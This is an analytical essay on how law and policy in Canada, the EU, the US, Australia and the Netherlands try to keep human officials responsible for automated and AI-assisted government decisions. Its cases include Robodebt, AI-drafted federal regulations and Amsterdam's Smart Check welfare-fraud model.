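Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires more human involvement when decisions have more serious effects. It applies to federal departments and covers systems that either assist or replace officials. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Effects on people are brief and reversible at level I, probably reversible and short-term at level II, hard to undo at level III, and permanent at level IV. At levels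 I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision.

This arrangement fits the argument better than a reviewer for every file, because it saves officials' time for the cases where mistakes do the most damage. But the department answers the questionnaire itself. It might class a mistaken demand for 3,200 euros as reversible because it can refund the money, and overlook the claimant who loses her home while she waits for the refund. It could then put the system at level II and leave out the reviewer.

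Precautions can also remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. The questionnaire gives each system a percentage for its impact, and a system scoring above 50 falls into level III or IV, where the requirement applies. If the department scores at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15 per cent from the impact score. A system that scored 55 would then drop to level II, although a wrong decision would hurt the claimant just as much.

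Departments must publish their assessments, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the results. These duties serve the premises about giving reasons and answering for decisions. A system at level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, so elected politicians must authorise the most serious uses. The directive requires training for staff who review decisions, but does not require departments to show that those staff can catch the system's mistakes. It is an internal government policy, so ministers can change it without passing a law.

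### What can the claimant demand?

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what the GDPR entitles a person to learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. It suggested that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step.

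The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible justification that a person or language model writes afterwards without regard to how the system worked. The court's suggestion about different data is less helpful because it describes the kind of counterfactual explanation that Pamuk warns against. Suppliers that cite trade secrets must still give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis, whose Wisconsin sentencing report contained scores from a secret formula, had no such procedure.

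The Austrian ruling supports the premise about reasons, but the right it interprets applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. An agency could therefore refuse to give a claimant the explanation by saying that an official made the decision, unless the claimant could show that the official drew strongly on the software.

Article 86 of the AI Act would close most of this gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human has signed the decision. An official who knew only that the system had flagged the case could not give such an explanation.

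It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, does not list the article among the postponed parts, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that she can demand an explanation now because the Act already lists benefits systems. An agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on ordinary administrative law, which often requires reasons for a decision whether a person or a machine made it.

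Even ordinary law sometimes relaxes its requirements for automated decisions. Germany's Social Code lets an agency omit the reasons for a decision issued with automated equipment if the circumstances of the case do not require them. The recipient can then ask for written reasons within a year. This is sensible for a routine benefit increase, but a demand for repayment would usually need reasons from the start.

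In the United States, the main federal rules on agencies' use of AI come from the president's budget office. In April 2025, its memorandum M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. For high-impact uses, it requires testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff and suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that do not meet the requirements, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

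The right to human review serves the premise about answering for results, but it is harder to use than it was under M-24-10. That memorandum also required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions involving AI and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. The new memorandum dropped both requirements, and people who do not know that software was involved are less likely to ask for a review. Both memoranda also limit the right to decisions for which AI output is a "principal basis", and an official's confirmation may be enough to place a decision outside that limit.

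Australian law authorised automated benefit decisions long before Robodebt. It lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" and treats their decisions as the Secretary's own. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where a taxpayer could not rely on a letter because nobody had made a decision. It also makes the Secretary formally responsible for what the programs do. Under Robodebt, the department still based debts on averaged income, which other parts of the law did not allow.

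Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission on Robodebt, recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. Agencies would have to explain on their websites how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review of decisions, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. She also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

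Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. The first-level rulings against Robodebt were not published, but now one claimant's successful appeal can alert lawyers, journalists and members of parliament to a fault that affects other claimants. Publishing these decisions does more to make officials answer for results than adding another reviewer inside the agency would.

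Two other Australian changes concern disclosure and named officials. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. This duty applies even if a person signs the decision, but a general policy will not tell a claimant why she received a demand. Since 2024, government policy on AI has also required agencies to name officials accountable for carrying it out, and the version in effect since December 2025 adds a named owner for each AI use that meets its criteria. This comes closer than most of these laws to requiring an identifiable responsible official. Whether this is accountability in Bovens's sense depends on whether a tribunal, auditor or parliamentary committee questions that official, and on whether she can change the system.

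### International commitments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Parties to the treaty must ensure accountability and responsibility for harm that AI causes to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also ensure that affected people get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself.

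The convention therefore supports the premises about giving reasons and answering for decisions, and it would still cover a decision that an official had signed. A claimant who could contest the system itself might get a faulty rule changed for everyone instead of only having her own debt cancelled. But the convention lets governments choose how to achieve this, does not require a named responsible person, and has no court of its own. A government could adopt a weak form of human review and report that it had complied.

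The convention is also not in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May, the Council of Europe announced, but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification in October. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems also delays much of what the convention could change in the EU.

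On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed that countries agree on a principle of human control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

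Burnham's main concern is that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. His proposal applies to the companies developing the most advanced systems and does not cover how an official should handle a claimant's file. Its first guardrail is closest to the premise about control, while the reporting and expert checks would make developers answer for some of what they do. Burnham also appealed to authorisation in saying that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

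A government could meet the first guardrail in its own offices and still treat claimants unlawfully. Robodebt worked as ministers wanted, and the people who had the power to stop it left it running. If countries extended the compact to public services, they would also have to decide who can require an agency to intervene when its leaders prefer not to.

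## Which decisions should people keep, and what makes their responsibility real?

Agencies don't have enough experienced officials to study every file properly. If they divide officials' time evenly, each file gets a couple of minutes, even when a mistake could make someone lose their home. Agencies therefore have to choose which decisions their staff should make themselves, and find another way to hold people responsible for the rest.

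### Ways to sort decisions

The most familiar test is how much discretion a decision requires. Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, argued in 2019 that AI suits tasks where cases are alike and the right answer is fairly certain, and that people should keep the complex and uncertain ones. German law uses a similar test for full automation. But this test doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. In the housing-benefit case, the rule on which month's wages count leaves no discretion, yet the claimant lost her home because it was applied wrongly.

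Under Canada's directive, the criteria are instead the harm and how easily the agency could undo it. These criteria are less helpful when every option could do permanent damage.

A further test is whether values conflict. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) divides the work of American agencies into three kinds. In routine casework, such as benefits and licences, officials match facts to fairly settled criteria. In technical rulemaking, they weigh scientific and economic evidence. Other decisions depend mainly on values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions. Caputo thinks that AI can help most with routine casework, and that it should not settle conflicts of value because no technical system can supply the democratic approval such choices need. In those conflicts, Caputo would have AI only set out the options and show who would gain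 or lose.

A single decision can include both routine steps and steps that require judgment. Caputo counts disability claims as routine casework, but two careful doctors can disagree about how much pain a person can work through. It makes more sense to sort the steps within a decision than the decision as a whole. Discretion and conflicts of value are reasons to have a person take a step. Severe consequences are often a reason to check the step more carefully instead, because a more accurate system would also make fewer severe mistakes.

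### A pension, a child and a pollution limit

Calculating a state pension mostly means applying fixed rules to a record of contributions, and parliament has already settled most of the conflicts of value. A system should do this calculation, which people have done badly. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the government had underpaid 134,000 pensioners, most of them women, by more than £1 billion in total. The errors went back to 1985, and the auditors blamed complicated rules and a heavy reliance on clerks working by hand. The government can pay arrears, but someone has to look for mistakes in time, and some of those pensioners had died before anyone did.

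Deciding whether to remove a child from a family requires discretion and means weighing the child's safety against the family's interest in staying together. Removal can do lasting harm, but so can leaving a child in a violent home, so reversibility gives little guidance. Software could search ten years of records for earlier injuries, or alert a social worker that a similar report came in last spring. A person who has met the family should decide whether to seek the child's removal, and a judge should hear the parents before making it permanent.

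In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles, which can lodge deep in the lungs, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Caputo notes that the change took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation. AI could summarise the medical studies, group the comments and estimate the effects of 8, 9 or 10 micrograms, but it could not settle how much risk to leave for people with asthma. Congress has told the agency to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety" and to ignore the cost, but left the agency to decide how wide the margin should be. Officials who answer to elected politicians should choose the limit and defend the margin in public. Caputo calls it "values laundering" if they simply adopt an AI model's figure, because doing so hides a political choice inside a calculation.

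### Could AI make agencies easier to check?

Caputo is more hopeful than most critics of automated government. American judges can rarely tell whether an agency got the science right, so they check whether it kept a record, gave reasons and replied to objections. Agencies learned to write for judges, and their documents became too long for almost anyone else to read. Caputo describes a trap in which government becomes harder to oversee as it gets better at solving complicated problems.

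He distinguishes knowing who is responsible from understanding what they decided. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the US Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters can now blame one person for what those agencies do, but they are no better able to follow thousands of technical decisions.

AI could make that easier by reducing the work of reading. A parliamentary committee's staff could ask a model which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how changing one would affect the estimate. A benefits agency could use a model to tell each claimant which document was missing.

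Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each important AI system, recording its purpose, test results, known weaknesses, updates and the official responsible for it. An update that significantly changed who gets a benefit would count as a change to the rule, so the agency would have to announce and explain it. Judges would presume the technical parts of a decision reasonable if independent auditors had verified that the agency tested its system properly. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests missed.

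One objection is that agencies would learn to write for auditors, just as they learned to write for judges. Caputo accepts that the plan fails if the work of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. He expects it to grow more slowly, because an auditor can reuse one test across many cases and checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. His expectation is plausible for pension calculations, where a second program can recompute the sum, but less so for summaries, which staff can check only against the whole file.

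### When a model drafts the rules

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, told colleagues that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule only had to be "good enough". According to one person at a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The sample document it produced there seemed to lack the text of the rule. The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since the start of 2025, so fewer people were left to catch such omissions.

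An official would still approve each rule. But suppose she asks a model for a rule on brake inspections and receives forty pages. She chose the subject, but the interval between inspections, the exemptions and the choice of accidents to cite as evidence all came from the model. She has decided those points only if she can explain why the interval is 12 months rather than 18, and would change it if the reason were poor. Otherwise, she has signed the rule but nobody in the department has made those choices. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer who works on regulation, criticised the plan in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026).

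American law may already forbid agencies from approving an AI model's output with almost no human review. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, point out that agencies must consider the evidence, respond to significant comments and give reasons for what they do. An earlier proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan to repeal a rule, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis think approving a model's output this way would probably be unlawful, though they accept that agencies may involve people much more in practice.

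The public might not notice if AI took over much of the work of rulemaking. In a thought experiment on Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, AI drafts a housing rule, analyses the comments and writes the replies, and a person reviews each draft. Commenters could receive more individual replies than usual, so the process might look more responsive than one run by overworked staff.

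It is unclear whether the Transportation Department has published any rule written this way. When ProPublica reported the plan, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Other agencies have since adopted similar tools. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

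Anyone who wants to challenge an AI-written rule in court must first know that AI wrote it. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't disclose which rules AI wrote and that readers can't reliably tell, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts also tend to presume that officials did their work properly. The legal group Student Defense has sued the Education Department to find out whether it used AI to review and answer comments.

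To show their part in making a rule, officials could write down the main choices and their reasons before asking a model to draft it. The agency could then publish that note with the rule and list any important choices that first appeared in the model's draft.

### Making responsibility real

Several arrangements could give a responsible official real control and let others check how she uses it. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from outside government offices.

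Naming an official who may depart from the system's output makes it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else. How well this works depends on what she has to justify. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify other aspects of their work did not help in the same way. An agency that judges its official by how many files she processes per hour should therefore expect little benefit from naming her.

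The responsible official also needs time and independent information, or she becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores when they could compare the scores with the caller's account. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people with more time were less likely to stick with an AI system's wrong suggestion. Both findings support giving officials fewer files and more access to original documents.

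If the agency keeps no record of what the system produced, nobody can later tell whether the official corrected it or copied it. Allegheny County had stored the scores its staff saw, so researchers could compare them with the scores the system should have shown and learn how staff responded to the wrong scores. For a language model, the agency should keep the instructions, the draft, the model version and the official's changes.

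Public registers address a different failure, which is that people do not know a system exists. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened registers of their AI systems in September 2020. Helsinki's early entries included chatbots for parking and maternity clinics, which few people would want to challenge. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned that such registers could become "ethics theater". There is little evidence that registers alone lead agencies to correct mistakes. They are most useful to journalists, lawyers and auditors, who can use an entry to ask for test results.

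An appeal helps when the first decision was wrong and the agency will not admit it. In recent years, British tribunals have decided most appeals over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in the claimant's favour. They can hear the claimant in person, so they do not have to rely on the department's file or any AI summary of it. But only about one in ten initial decisions reaches them, so appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected.

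Outside auditors can find patterns that can't be seen in any single file. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that identified gender from photographs of faces. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' software again, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and the other two had also improved. Two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates above 20 per cent for the same group, so being named in public seems to have contributed to the improvements.

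A legal duty to commission an audit can achieve little. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 but lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

### Amsterdam tests a fairer system

Amsterdam tried to use many of these safeguards in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications staff should investigate. An investigation could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations but find a real problem in a higher share of them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

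Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. The Dutch government's public algorithm register described the system, including the check an employee would make of flagged applications. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports code and documents, and ran tests for its journalists on data that privacy law did not let them see.

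Amsterdam consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents people on benefits. Its members raised concerns about bias and personal data and identified variables that might lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before the pilot, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised the city, objected to the whole idea. He told Braun, Geiger and Guo that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard that Amsterdam planned to score every applicant (*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*).

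Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on past applications and had experts investigate the ones it flagged. The results for two groups show why "unbiased" needs a definition. Of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch citizenship, the first version flagged about 530, including 177 who did not need investigating. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, including 137 who did not. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were more likely to be flagged needlessly. But roughly 40 per cent of the flagged Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 33 per cent of the others, so on that measure the model treated the Dutch worse.

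When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one of these measures equal across groups usually makes another less equal. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that faced one. This was a choice between values, even though the system was doing what Caputo would call routine casework.

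The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training. When they tested the model again, the change had removed most of the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but it had widened a gap they had not tried to correct, between full-time parents and everyone else.

From June to August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to face a needless investigation, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to face one, which reversed the earlier pattern. Investigations increased but were barely more likely to find a problem than before. One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of people on benefits. A higher threshold could have fixed that. It is harder to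 explain why the bias reversed, and some of the reversal may be chance because the city had only three months of applications.

Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the system. Openresearch.amsterdam says the pilot's results were positive on the chosen measures and that the city council ended the project over concerns that matched those of the Participatieraad. Lighthouse Reports gives a less favourable account of how the model performed, which is more convincing because it published the figures behind it. The politicians may still have acted mainly on the wider objections.

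Amsterdam's safeguards showed that the model was unfair while the city could still stop it, although they did not produce a fair one. Robodebt's managers had legal warnings before launch but kept the scheme running for more than four years. Amsterdam had decided in advance what to measure, and its elected politicians could end the project without having to admit to breaking the law.

A weakness of the pilot was that the model replaced the usual selection by staff, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It could have let staff select from a random half. Stopping the model also did not make the old process fair. The city's own tests had found that staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and staff can't be retrained by reweighting past cases, as a model can. A city that holds software to this standard should also test its caseworkers against it.

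### Answering for a system

An AI agent that manages housing benefit might read payroll entries, request documents, adjust payments and write letters all day. Nobody could approve each step, so the responsible official would choose the agent, limit what it may do and monitor the results. For example, she could let it increase payments but not reduce them. She could also make it stop if it issued more than 200 repayment demands in a day, and a limit like that would have interrupted Robodebt.

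She may have more control this way than by reading files because, as Caputo points out, one correction to a shared system changes every later case. Ministers have long answered for departmental decisions they never saw.

Monitoring an agent for rare mistakes takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in one file out of every 1,000. If staff check 500 random files, they have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance, they must check about 3,000 files, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Caputo suggests having other AI systems examine every case and send the suspicious ones to people. This would take far less staff time, but a checker built on a similar model may miss the same mistakes, so staff would still need to test it with planted errors.

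Monitoring also finds only what someone thought to measure. After Amsterdam corrected for nationality, the gap for parents grew. An agent's supplier may change the underlying model overnight, so last month's test results no longer apply. Caputo's rule about significant updates would at least require the agency to test and explain the change.

The strongest objection to treating responsibility for the system as enough is that it gives the claimant who lost her home no reason why she had to pay. The official could truthfully tell her that the agent had met its target of 99.9 per cent accuracy, but that answers a parliamentary committee's question about the agency, not hers. Even a very low error rate does not remove the duty to look at a case when someone objects.

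Holding someone responsible for the system, rather than each decision, can be enough for small steps that the agency can easily reverse, such as requesting a payslip or correcting an address. Before the agency takes money from someone, a person with the power to cancel the demand should examine any objection, using the original documents. Discretionary choices, such as whether to waive a debt, should go to an official from the start. Many people will never object because they are ill or afraid, or have moved house, so the agency should also check a random sample of unchallenged demands.
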